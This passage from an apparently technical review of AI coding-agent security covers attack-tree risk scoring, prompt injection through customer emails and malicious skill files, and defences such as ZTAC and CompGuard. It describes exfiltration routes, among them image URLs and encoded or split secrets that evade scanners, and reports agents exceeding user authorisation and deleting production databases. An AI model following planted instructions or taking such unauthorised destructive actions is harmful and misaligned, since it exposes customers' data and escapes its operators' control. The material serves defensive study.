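Here ℓᵢⱼ is the likelihood of vector j for objective i, and I is the impact. For each objective, the analyst takes the highest likelihood among its vectors, because an attacker will choose the easiest one. They then take the lowest of these values, because the harm requires all the objectives. A score of 9 is very high, 6 is high, 3 or 4 is moderate, 2 is low and 1 is very low.

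### Customer data theft on OpenClaw

The worked case is realistic but hypothetical. A developer runs an online booking service and uses OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, on their own workstation. The agent can run shell commands, edit files, browse the web, query the production database and answer customers' emails. The developer gives it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The sandbox is off, which is the default.

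Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets and nine impact scenarios. In the main scenario, a malicious customer with little technical skill emails hidden instructions to the support address. The attack succeeds only if the agent follows the instructions and other customers' data then leaves the system.

| Configuration | Agent follows the instructions | Data leaves the system | Likelihood × impact | Risk |
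|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | High | High | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Shell commands run in a container without network access | High | High | 3 × 3 | 9 |
| Container, approved email recipients only, and links removed from replies if they could carry data | High | Low | 1 × 3 | 3 |

The container blocks network commands from the shell, but the email tool runs outside it. The agent can also put data in the address of an image, which Telegram fetches automatically when it displays the reply. Either route is enough to keep the second objective rated high. The injection objective stays high throughout because the agent's job is to read customers' emails.

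The final score of 3 depends on finding every exit, because one missed exit with a high likelihood would return the score to 9. According to the paper's appendix, OpenClaw's browser also runs outside the container. The two added controls cover email and chat replies, so an analyst would want to check the browser separately before accepting the lower score. The score also depends on the capability ratings. If an attacker's fit is high, closing an exit reduces that vector only to moderate under the combination table, which would make the risk 6.

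None of the nine scenarios is itself code execution or host compromise. OpenClaw's agent already has a shell, so running a command is a step towards other harms. The closest scenario is a configuration change that weakens the agent's security controls, which the paper rates as high impact but doesn't score. A team with a coding agent would have to build that tree itself. In the failing-test example, the objectives for the editor route would be to get the agent to write a harmful setting and the editor to act on it.

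Eight of the nine scenarios have a high impact, so impact does little to separate them. Their order depends almost entirely on the likelihoods.

### A database mistake without an attacker

In another scenario, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition about payment, so it cancels paid bookings too. Customers receive false cancellation notices, and the payment system tries to refund them.

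Van hamme and colleagues rate the chance of such an error as moderate. The chance that the faulty command takes effect is high, because the agent can change any record. The overall likelihood is the lower of the two, moderate (2), and multiplying it by the impact (3) gives a risk of 6. If the agent's database account is read-only, the chance of the command taking effect falls to low, which reduces the risk to 3.

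A read-only account would also have stopped the agent from doing what the developer asked. The paper's other suggestion, holding each change until a person confirms it, suits this request better, but the paper doesn't score it.

The impact rating is debatable too. MATRA rates each scenario at the highest level found for any threat source, and it rates deliberate corruption of the database as high. The paper's matrix rates accidental corruption as moderate, which would give scores of 4 and 2 instead of 6 and 3. Records of past accidents could help decide between the two ratings. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes reports of file damage by agents. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 23% involved total data loss and 17% partial loss. People may be more likely to report a loss they couldn't undo, so these shares are probably too high for accidents in general.

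The same database could also fail if an injected instruction made the agent run very resource-intensive queries. That scenario scores 9, or 3 once limits on queries are in place. The container doesn't help with either database scenario, because the agent needs to reach the database to do its work.

### Easiest path and whole attack surface

The risk score describes the easiest path to the harm, so the data-theft score didn't change when the container blocked one way out. Van hamme and colleagues recommend also looking at the full attack surface, meaning the exposure across all feasible vectors. By that measure the container helped, because the data had fewer ways out. They give no formula or worked figure for it, so for now it is more a reminder to read the whole tree than an alternative score.

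They also concede that their rule may underestimate risk when several moderate paths interact. Suppose an attacker has five independent ways to reach an objective, each with a 20% chance of success. The rule keeps the highest value, 20%, but the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Taking the lowest likelihood among the objectives has the opposite effect. If two objectives each have an independent 50% chance, both succeed only 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Real vectors are also rarely independent. A model that ignores instructions hidden in an email will probably ignore similar ones on a web page, so the extra vectors may add less to the likelihood than calculated.

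Repeated attempts have much the same effect as extra paths. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the chance of at least one success in K independent tries, each with probability p:

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The malicious customer can send more than one email, so a likelihood based on a single attempt may be far too low.

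### Expert judgement and the skill-file experiment

In MATRA, likelihoods come from expert judgement. Van hamme and colleagues argue that the coarse scale and the written rating for each vector limit the subjectivity, since a reviewer can see and challenge each rating. This is an advantage over giving a single overall impression. But they don't test whether independent analysts would choose the same ratings, and a difference of one level can change a score from 3 to 6. They suggest using results from security benchmarks or operational logs to improve the estimates.

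Yang and colleagues' experiment on malicious skills provides the kind of figure an analyst might use. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road company whose engineers were starting to use coding agents, and tested two agents available there, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code.

The researchers took 471 Linux attack commands from Atomic Red Team, a public library of security tests. Six language models each wrote a harmless-sounding description of every command, which produced 2,826 skill files. Each file presented its command as a required setup step. The researchers then asked the agents to build a simple web app, with automatic approval for every action and a limit of 120 seconds.

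| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 2,816 | 2,813 |
| Attack success, by majority vote of three judge models | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Attack success, after correcting one kind of judging error | 96.1% | 74.0% |
| Attack success for data-theft commands | 95.5% | 38.5% |

The model that wrote the description made little difference, especially for Gemini CLI. The kind of command mattered much more for Qwen Code, so even one experiment's average could mislead a team worried mainly about data theft.

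An attack counted as successful if the agent said that it would run the command or confirmed that it had. A separate check found evidence of execution in only one of the 5,629 runs. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the time limit and the sandbox, not to caution by the agents. That is plausible, but it leaves the rate of execution unknown. In MATRA's terms, the experiment provides evidence about the objective that the agent follows planted instructions, but much weaker evidence about whether harm would result.

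The judges were another source of uncertainty. For Qwen Code, the three judge models, each used alone, would have given success rates of 22.4%, 72.3% and 94.8%. A researcher labelled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the judges' votes, and those labels led to an overall estimate of 70.9%, close to the majority-vote rate.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how such errors distort comparisons. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is:

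tα + f(1 − α)

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The expected measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of error on the two systems.

### Why a rate from one setup transfers poorly

Yang and colleagues ran Gemini CLI with Gemini 3 Flash. *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested the same combination with plainly harmful instructions hidden in otherwise legitimate skills, and measured a success rate of 62.2%. It used different attacks and tasks, and measured whether the agent carried out the instruction, not whether it declared an intention to, as Yang and colleagues did. Any of these differences could account for much of the gap of more than 30 points. Across the eight models for which *Skill-Inject* reports this measure, the rate ranged from 8.5% to 68.3%.

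A model's resistance to attack in one kind of work can be a poor guide to its resistance in another. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried handwritten injections on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 during multi-step web browser tasks, and none of 140 attempts succeeded. In a coding harness, malicious skill files succeeded against the same two models in up to 40 of 40 and 79 of 100 runs. An analyst who relied on the browser result would have wrongly rated the likelihood of a successful attack on the coding agent as low.

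Saban attributes the difference to safety training that concentrates on browsers. The type of file may also matter. Schmotz and colleagues point out that a skill consists entirely of instructions, so a model can't protect itself by refusing to follow them.

The rate also depends on whether the agent opens the malicious file. *SkillHarm* (2026) reports that in many apparent attack failures the agent never engaged with the poisoned file, and that success rates were much higher among runs in which it did. A team whose agent loads the same skill for every task should use the higher figure for that skill.

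MATRA's levels are coarse enough that some of this variation doesn't change the rating. An analyst might reasonably rate both 62% and 96% as high, but 0% and 100% belong at opposite ends of any scale. Published rates are therefore most useful when the model, harness, task and definition of success all resemble the team's own. Otherwise, the team will probably learn more from a small trial on its actual setup than from a large study of a different one.

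### Measured rates for accidents

The same problem affects estimates of mistakes. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless requests, such as tidying a folder, and counted the runs in which they went beyond what the user had authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which tends to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% in Claude Code. With GLM-4.6 in Claude Code, removing a passage that spelled out what the user had authorised raised the rate from 0% to 17.1%.

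In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt reported incidents in simulated environments and ran five current models on them. Of the 72 incidents in their catalogue that had caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In the rebuilt incidents without an attacker, the models caused harm in 20% to 31% of sessions, depending on the model. In control versions without the hazard blamed for the incident, the rate was at most 1%. Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm, and differences between models only 2%.

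One of the incidents resembles the booking mistake. In 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's production database. In the rebuilt version, a project's tests used the live database, so running them erased its records, which the models did in about half of the sessions. Codex and Claude Code each had three sessions on the same task. Both asked for permission first, and neither erased anything. Three sessions each are too few to show that these products are safer, particularly since the same two models had caused the harm only once in six sessions in the researchers' own harness.

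The 20% to 31% figure applies only where the hazard is already present. To estimate the chance of an accident on an ordinary working day, a team also needs to know how often its agent works on a project with this kind of hazard, such as tests connected to the live database.

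## Severity scores, exploitation forecasts and incident records

A team can look up some figures instead of estimating them. Public databases give severity scores for most known software flaws, including many in coding agents and editors. Unlike a MATRA rating, these scores don't account for a particular team's data or controls.

### What each published aid measures

| Aid | Question it answers | Form of the answer |
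|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How severe is this flaw? | A score from 0 to 10 |
| EPSS | How likely is it that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days? | A probability |
| SSVC | How urgently should this organisation act? | A category, such as Track or Act |
| KEV catalogue | Have attackers already exploited it? | An entry with a date, or no entry |
| AIVSS | How severe is this flaw in an AI agent? | A score from 0 to 10 |

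The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates properties of the flaw itself. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, describe version 3.1 as the most widely accepted. An analyst records how an attacker reaches the flaw (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user has to take part (UI). The analyst also rates the damage to confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A). Each answer has a numerical value, and for a flaw that affects only the vulnerable component the formulas are:

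Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The base score is the sum of the exploitability and impact scores, rounded and capped at 10. The worst answer to every question gives about 3.9 for exploitability and 5.9 for impact, so every flaw with those answers scores 9.8.

Severity is only part of what a team needs to know. The SANS Internet Storm Center points out that a vulnerability scored 9.8 that sits unexploited in obscure software is less dangerous in practice than one scored 6.5 that ransomware groups are using.

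The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) addresses that problem with a machine-learning model that updates its forecasts daily. Databases often show the forecast beside a percentile, and the two are easy to confuse. In an example from GitHub (2024), a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means that a vulnerability has a 90.534% chance of being exploited within 30 days, and that this chance is higher than for 95% of other vulnerabilities. The two numbers differ widely for lower-ranked vulnerabilities. Among 113 flaws that Hellsten and colleagues compared, the median forecast was 3%, so a flaw could rank above half of them and still have little chance of being exploited that month. If each flaw's monthly chance stayed constant, the median over a year would be 35%.

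Version 5 of EPSS took effect on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 flaws. Empirical Security, which develops the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 scored 0.633 on a ranking test, against 0.514 for version 4. A random guess would score about 0.025 and a perfect model 1.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which Carnegie Mellon University developed in 2019, uses a decision tree instead of a score. In one version, analysts assess whether anyone is exploiting the flaw, whether an attacker could automate the attack, how much control it would give the attacker, and how much the affected system matters to the organisation and the public. Their answers lead to a decision of Track, Track*, Attend or Act, from least to most urgent.

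The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. An entry's date shows when CISA added it, which may be well after the attacks began. A flaw that isn't in the catalogue may still have been exploited.

### OWASP's adjustment for agents

CVSS does not measure how easily planted text can redirect a model, or how much more dangerous a skill becomes when combined with others. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillVetBench* that skills with data-exposure problems averaged only 1.84 under CVSS and those with supply-chain problems 2.30, although their system classed both groups as suspicious. These averages are approximate because a language model supplied the answers used to calculate the scores.

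OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tries to fill this gap. The current version, 0.8, dates from 19 March 2026, according to Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. It takes a CVSS 4.0 base score, B, and adds part of the remaining distance to 10:

AIVSS = [B + (10 − B) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M

F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control through natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, work with other agents, and self-modification. T is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. M is 1 for weak or absent mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

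In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker uses prompt injection to shift an online assistant's goal little by little until it gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, because the attack is difficult and the damage limited. Six factors count in full (language, context, unpredictability, opacity, memory and self-modification) and autonomy counts as half, so F is 6.5. With T at 0.97 and M at 1, the result is:

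2.1 + 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 ≈ 7.1

The rating rises from Low to High. OWASP concludes that most of the risk in such a case comes from how the agent is set up, so limiting its autonomy or memory will help more than patching the original flaw.

Another OWASP example also starts with prompt injection, but this agent can run code and reach internal systems. It has a CVSS score of 9.4 and an AIVSS score of 9.9, so prompt injection has no single score. The example also counts the agent's abilities twice, because code execution and access to other systems raise the CVSS score and then receive the maximum score under "tools".

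The formula also makes it hard to tell flaws apart by score. If F is 6.5 for every flaw in an agent, the unmitigated score is roughly 6.3 + 0.37B, so the whole CVSS scale is compressed into the top 3.7 points. All ten of OWASP's worked examples score High or Critical, seven of them Critical. OWASP tells users to treat scores within a band as equivalent, so those seven are tied. Only one pair of examples reverses order after the adjustment, although OWASP says it can reshuffle a ranking considerably.

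Strong mitigations can reduce a score by at most a third, because OWASP reasons that no control removes all of an agent's risk. Even a control that closed the route completely would lower the 9.9 only to 6.6. OWASP calls this limit provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report results.

A team can apply AIVSS before anyone has found a flaw. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 threats to Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The paper scores each threat separately for every system design it affects, and eight threats score High in at least one.

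### How far the scores agree

Hellsten and colleagues compared CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner, a threat score owned by Lockheed Martin, where three of the paper's six authors work. They tested the four on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers disrupted in 2015, which yielded 659 vulnerability records covering 592 distinct flaws. SSVC put 621 of the records in its least urgent category and only two in its most urgent.

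The detailed comparison used the 113 flaws that had scores under both versions 2 and 3 of CVSS. Scores under the two versions differed by 1.52 points on average, and by 5.7 points in one case. EPSS and IronMiner ranked the flaws in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean identical rankings. These two rankings agreed only moderately with CVSS, and SSVC agreed weakly with all the others.

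The SSVC result may be weak evidence about SSVC itself, because at least three quarters of the 113 flaws fell into the same category, which left little variation to compare. The study also did not use the scores to produce a repair plan, so its suggestion that the choice of score could change a defender's priorities is plausible but untested.

Hellsten and colleagues propose combining the scores in a weighted sum, and acknowledge that choosing the weights would require judgement. Hossain and colleagues keep theirs separate, because a low CVSS score beside a high score for agent-specific risk is informative. For a coding agent, separate scores seem more useful, since a sum would hide the cases that CVSS underrates.

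### CVSS and EPSS on a fixed budget

In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) asked which score would have selected more of the flaws that CISA later listed as exploited, if a security team could examine only 5% of newly published flaws. To avoid hindsight, they reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication, then checked whether CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog in the following 180 days.

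| | 17 March to 31 December 2025 | January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible flaws | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Places on each list | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws that CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Of these, selected by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Of these, selected by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Possible CVSS results under other tie-breaks | 3 to 9 | 1 to 5 |
| CVSS places filled from flaws tied at 9.8 | 1,678 | 589 |

On average, a random list of the same size would have included two of the 40 flaws in 2025. CVSS did somewhat better than the random list and EPSS did much better, regardless of how ties were broken. The 2026 result is inconclusive because there were only 11 flaws and breaking ties differently could have put EPSS ahead.

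So many flaws tied at 9.8 that CVSS scores alone couldn't determine most of the list, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled the remaining places with the flaws published earliest. A team that repairs the highest scores first may be choosing among tied flaws by whatever order its software happens to list them in.

The source of a score matters too. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) distributes CVSS scores, but most of those in the study came from other organisations. Without the other organisations' scores, CVSS would have caught one flaw in 2025 and none in 2026. A flaw that CISA added to its catalogue in March 2026 had a CVSS score of 9.9 and an EPSS forecast of 3.5% a week after publication. By day 30, an NVD score of 8.8 had replaced the 9.9, the forecast had risen to 63.8%, and only the EPSS list still included the flaw.

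Both scores caught fewer than half of the listed flaws in each period. The study also counts every flaw as the same amount of work, although one repair may take minutes and another weeks. It used version 4 of EPSS.

### Routes that have no score

Published CVSS scores, EPSS forecasts and KEV entries all require the flaw to have a CVE identifier. An attack route through a workspace may never get one. In the failing-test example, the agent is allowed to edit the settings file and the editor is supposed to apply it, so both vendors can say that their product works as designed. Anthropic took that position on Adversa AI's TrustFall report. Without a CVE identifier, a scanner that checks installed versions against a vulnerability database would find nothing wrong.

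An analyst who has already found such a route can score it by hand. CVSS 4.0 has separate ratings for damage to systems beyond the vulnerable one, which suits a route that starts in the agent and ends in the editor. But the analyst has to find the route without help from CVSS. EPSS has a further limitation because it is trained partly on data from sensors and decoy machines that record attacks. These are probably much better at detecting attacks on servers than at detecting a sentence in a README that leads an agent to change a setting.

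There is still a good case for using the scores. Hossain and colleagues note that security teams already build CVSS into their tickets, repair deadlines and release rules. A team can therefore install a Cursor update within days because of a 9.8 score, but may overlook a route that has only a written description. The scores are also comparable across products, and no team could model every flaw itself when the NVD published nearly 40,000 in the nine and a half months of the 2025 sample. SecurityBrief reports that FIRST, which maintains EPSS, urges organisations to use both EPSS and CISA's catalogue. For a coding agent, these aids are best suited to deciding how soon to update the harness, the editor and Git. A team could also give its own unlisted routes a CVSS score so that they enter the same repair queue, provided that it records who chose the ratings and why.

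### What incident records add

Incident records describe events that have happened or that researchers have demonstrated, whether or not they have a CVE identifier. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) gathered 602 candidate reports and merged duplicates to produce 487 records from 2022 to 2026. They classified 451 under OWASP's list of ten risks for AI agents. The other 36 were outside its scope, mostly because they concerned perception or planning failures in systems without generative AI.

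| How the event became public | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| A researcher's or vendor's disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involved real harm, but this figure mainly reflects how many disclosures and demonstrations the registry contains. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts are not rates, because nobody knows how many agents ran without incident. The counts also depend on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative system itself acted, 24% involved real harm, but this rises to 31% without one prolific research website and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

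The share of harmful events with no adversary depends heavily on which incidents a catalogue includes. It was 47% in the Agent Incident Registry and 86% in the catalogue behind *Replication of Agentic Security Events*.

The individual records are more useful than the totals. For example, a team can read the record of Replit's deletion of a production database and check whether its own agent has the same access. The registry can also reveal gaps in testing. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 prompt-injection cases, and found that every benchmark case involved an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake.

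The records contain much less information about which defences work, because the sources for 390 of the 487 don't report how any control performed. The researchers work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they declare as a conflict of interest.

### Ranking bugs or classes of bug

*Bad Vibes*, presented by Ashkenazi and Tsukerman at the security conference Black Hat Asia 2026, reports finding the same few kinds of bug about 70 times in coding agents. Its closing slides put the count above 81.

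| Class | Reports | Products affected | CVE identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways around checks on commands | 26 | 16 | 7 |
| Ways around limits on file access | 43 | 15 | 9 |
| Sandbox escapes | 13 | 5 | 1 |

Codex accounted for ten of the reports, none of which had a CVE identifier. A team that compared products by CVE count would have judged it safer than Cursor, which had 13 reports and three identifiers. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman say a short CVE record probably doesn't mean an agent has few vulnerabilities. Larger vendors generally fixed the bugs quickly but were slow to assign identifiers.

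There is a strong argument for ranking classes of bugs as well as individual bugs. If a team lists each bug separately, the risk appears to vanish with every update, even though the next version may well contain another bug of the same kind. The GitSpawn flaw, for example, came back in Claude Code after a fix. If the team also ranks the class, it can keep the likelihood high until it changes something that affects every bug in that class.

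Individual bugs still need their own entries, because teams need to know which version fixes each one, and bugs in the same class differ in how easily an attacker can use them. The counts partly reflect what two researchers chose to look for, so they show that these classes recur across products, but not that they cause the most harm. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman recommend running the agent in a container or virtual machine. This limits the damage from all three classes, including bugs without an identifier, although handoffs through a shared project folder remain possible.

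## Deciding which risks to reduce first

The highest-ranked risk isn't always the best one to reduce first. A sandbox may weaken a dozen attack routes at once, while a fix for the worst route may stop the agent from running builds. A team therefore has to compare controls by how many routes each one closes, what it leaves open and how much ordinary work it prevents. Published studies rarely measure all of this on one system. The main exception is Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), which Commey built to close the gaps between names and the objects they refer to.

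### How ZTAC limits an agent

ZTAC assumes that an adversary already controls the agent completely. The agent runs in a "cell", a sandbox where it can't read its own workspace, open a network connection or start a program. It can only send signed requests to a broker, a separate program that acts on its behalf.

The broker first checks who sent the request. It then identifies the file, program or network address the request would actually affect, and applies the policy to that object. The policy may allow the action, refuse it or require a person's approval. The broker carries out allowed and approved actions and keeps a signed log.

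Suppose the agent in the failing-test example asks to edit a file in a folder that is really a link to the editor's settings folder. The broker follows the link, shows the reviewer the file's real location and waits for a decision. An approval covers only that change to that file, can be used once and expires after ten minutes.

Programs that the broker starts, such as the test runner, run in a sandbox generated from the same policy. Without the sandbox, a test could read a password file that the broker would have blocked it from reading. These programs can't request approval, so the sandbox blocks anything the broker would have held for review.

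### The 74 attacks

Commey wrote 74 attacks and ran them against ZTAC and several simpler configurations. Scripts issued the requests instead of a model, so the results don't depend on how often an injection succeeds. Each attack had its own check of what had happened. For example, unique strings stood in for passwords, and the check searched for them in responses and in the logs of local servers. For some handoffs, the check simulated the developer by running the planted file outside the sandbox after the session. Editor tasks and agent hooks need an interactive editor, so for those the check only confirmed that the harmful file was in place.

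All 74 attacks worked against an agent with no defences. The table shows how many succeeded against the other configurations.

| Kind of attack | Attacks | Allowlist | Allowlist and command sandbox | ZTAC | Held for review by ZTAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access | 15 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 5 |
| Program execution | 21 | 18 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Handoffs | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Network | 9 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
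| Forged or replayed requests | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Misused approvals | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent acting without the broker | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 74 | 66 | 56 | 2 | 14 |

The command sandbox imitates those in current products. Commands inside it can read anything on the machine, but can write only to the workspace and a temporary folder, and have no network access. The sandbox did nothing about harmful files inside the workspace, so all eight handoffs worked. Of the ten attacks that reproduced published incidents, the sandbox stopped four, while ZTAC blocked seven and held the other three for review.

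The totals exaggerate the difference somewhat. Eleven attacks forge requests or misuse approvals, and they were bound to succeed against the simpler configurations, which have neither signed requests nor an approval step. Of the other 63 attacks, 45 succeeded against the command sandbox and two against ZTAC, which is still a large gap.

Both attacks that beat ZTAC sent a secret to a permitted address, one after encoding it and the other after splitting it in half. ZTAC scans outgoing requests for recognisable secrets, but Commey accepts that scanning for patterns can't stop either method.

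### What each part of ZTAC contributes

An ablation removes part of a system to see what difference it makes. Commey ran 14 of these, as well as a version of ZTAC without the cell. These removals had the largest effects:

| Removed defence | Additional attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Approval of sensitive requests | 18 |
| The cell around the agent | 10 |
| The policy's file rules in the sandbox for started programs | 7 |
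| Finding the real file before deciding | 5 |
| The sandbox for started programs and the special restrictions on Git, together | 5 |
| Signed requests | 3 |
| Strict limits on network destinations | 3 |

The approval step made the largest difference, but its value depends on the reviewer. In the main test, nobody answered the requests, so the 14 attacks held for approval went no further. Without the approval step, sensitive requests ran automatically and 13 of those 14 attacks succeeded. The result would be much the same with a reviewer who approves everything.

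Testing defences by removing one at a time can also understate their value. Two parts of ZTAC prevent an attacker from swapping a folder between the broker's check and its use of the folder. Removing either one let no more attacks through, but removing both let the swap succeed in all ten trials. A team that kept only the defences whose individual removal let more attacks through would have dropped both. The counts also depend on how many attacks of each kind Commey chose to write, so they are a poor guide to which attacks a team will face.

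### What ZTAC costs

ZTAC completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven workflows. The simpler configurations completed everything. The failed workflows involved creating a Python virtual environment, running a build that starts other programs, and committing all edited files in one step. The build failure is the most serious for a coding agent, because build tools routinely start other programs. ZTAC forbids this partly so that no leftover program can interfere between requests. Commey suggests that a Linux feature for tracking a program and all its descendants could allow a looser rule, but hasn't built a Linux version. The delay of about four milliseconds per request is less of a problem.

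Commey alone wrote ZTAC, the attacks and the sample work, and tested them on macOS with one small Python project and no off-the-shelf agent. Commey also fixed ZTAC whenever the tests exposed a flaw, so its score of two in 74 probably makes it look better than it is. The command sandbox's failure on handoffs is more reliable evidence, because it follows from what such a sandbox covers and matches Pillar Security's findings in real products.

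### Other ways to limit an agent

Shah and Kathrotia built CompGuard to defend against attacks that chain harmless tools together. Each tool must declare in advance which files, network addresses and environment variables it needs. A supervisor grants access to those for a single call, then ends the tool's process and withdraws the permission. CompGuard also tracks secrets as they move between files, so it can stop one tool from sending a password that another has copied into a report.

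*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) instead divides permissions among agents. Before any agent reads the project, its system, CapScope, makes a separate model call to predict which permissions the task will need, using only the user's request and the file names. The harness sets these permissions as the maximum. A coordinating agent then gives each sub-agent a share of them, so that the one running the tests can't edit source code, even if the test output contains an injected instruction to do so.

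*A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) assigns permissions by role. Each agent belongs to one of five tiers, from read-only to unrestricted. Installation fails if the agent's definition lists a tool that its tier doesn't allow. The harness determines whether the limits still apply once the agent is running. Madatha found that Claude Code enforced them, while Codex and several other harnesses did little or nothing to enforce them.

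NVIDIA's AI Red Team considers three controls mandatory: blocking network access except to known-good addresses, blocking writes outside the workspace, and blocking writes to configuration files anywhere. The list is based on the team's experience, not a published test.

| Control | Attacks that worked without it | Attacks that worked with it | Measured cost | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command sandbox, added to an allowlist | 66 of 74 | 56 of 74 | None | Handoffs, and secrets that commands can read |
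| ZTAC | 74 of 74 | 2 of 74, with 14 held | 3 of 7 workflows failed | Encoded secrets and careless approvals |
| CompGuard | 73% to 85%, depending on the model | Under 1% | False alarms in 2 of 100 tasks | Small leaks before it stops a tool |
| CapScope | 47 of 75 | 3 of 75 | Average run took 316 seconds instead of 145 | Code that a permitted test run executes |
| Permission tiers | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Harnesses that ignore the tiers |
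| NVIDIA's mandatory controls | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Build scripts and tests |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable because each study used its own attacks and models. The difference within a row is more informative, although ZTAC, CompGuard and CapScope were each evaluated on tests that their own developers designed.

CompGuard's ablation gives the best evidence on where to enforce a limit. Shah and Kathrotia switched off enforcement by the operating system and kept only a filter that inspected tool calls. The success rate of the core attacks fell only from 79.6% to 66.9%. In tasks that involved injecting a shell command, the rate rose from 57.1% to 63.3%, because the model responded to the filter's error messages by rewriting the command in a form the filter missed. The filter cut the rate for planted Git hooks from 97.1% to 3.1%, perhaps because hooks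 are stored in a predictable place.

Limits don't necessarily make an agent less useful. With CompGuard, the agent completed 98 of 100 ordinary tasks, against 91 without it, because it no longer ran out of turns. These results come from one set of runs, so another group would need to repeat them before anyone relied on the improvement.

Bouras and colleagues tested different kinds of permission on five small repair tasks, with 75 runs for each kind. With no limits, the injected action ran 47 times. A fixed list of forbidden paths and commands only reduced this to 46, because the action looked like normal project work. Permissions tailored to the task reduced it to 33 when every agent shared them, and to 3 when they were divided among the agents.

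CapScope didn't make the model more cautious. The model attempted the injected action in 34 of the 75 runs, and the permission check blocked nearly all of those attempts. The model sometimes tried again after being blocked, which accounts for some of the extra time. The agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 72 without limits, and two of the failures happened because the predicted permissions left out a necessary edit. The study used only one model.

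Madatha tested the permission tiers and related checks with 45 deliberately faulty inputs, and they caught every one, but Madatha says this is not evidence of how well they work in practice. A survey in the same paper found that fewer than 1% of 6,145 agent configuration files on GitHub declared any limits on permissions. The figure is rough because it rests on only 31 genuine declarations, but it suggests that few projects use even the limits their harness offers.

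### Where the proposals agree

None of these proposals relies on the model to recognise an attack. ZTAC, CompGuard and NVIDIA's guidance all use operating-system limits on the programs an agent starts, and Bouras and colleagues say CapScope needs a sandbox as well. NVIDIA says a harness can inspect a command before it starts, but can't monitor or control what the resulting program does.

Most of them also specially protect files that can cause code to run later, but they differ over whether a person may approve a change to those files. ZTAC blocks direct changes to Git's internal files but lets a reviewer approve a new editor task. CompGuard requires approval through a separate terminal for changes to Git hooks and continuous integration files. NVIDIA does not let anyone approve changes to an agent's own configuration. The disagreement is about how far to trust users, and there is now some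 evidence on that.

### Asking the user

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of permission prompts. The company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97% by August 2026. Most requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command.

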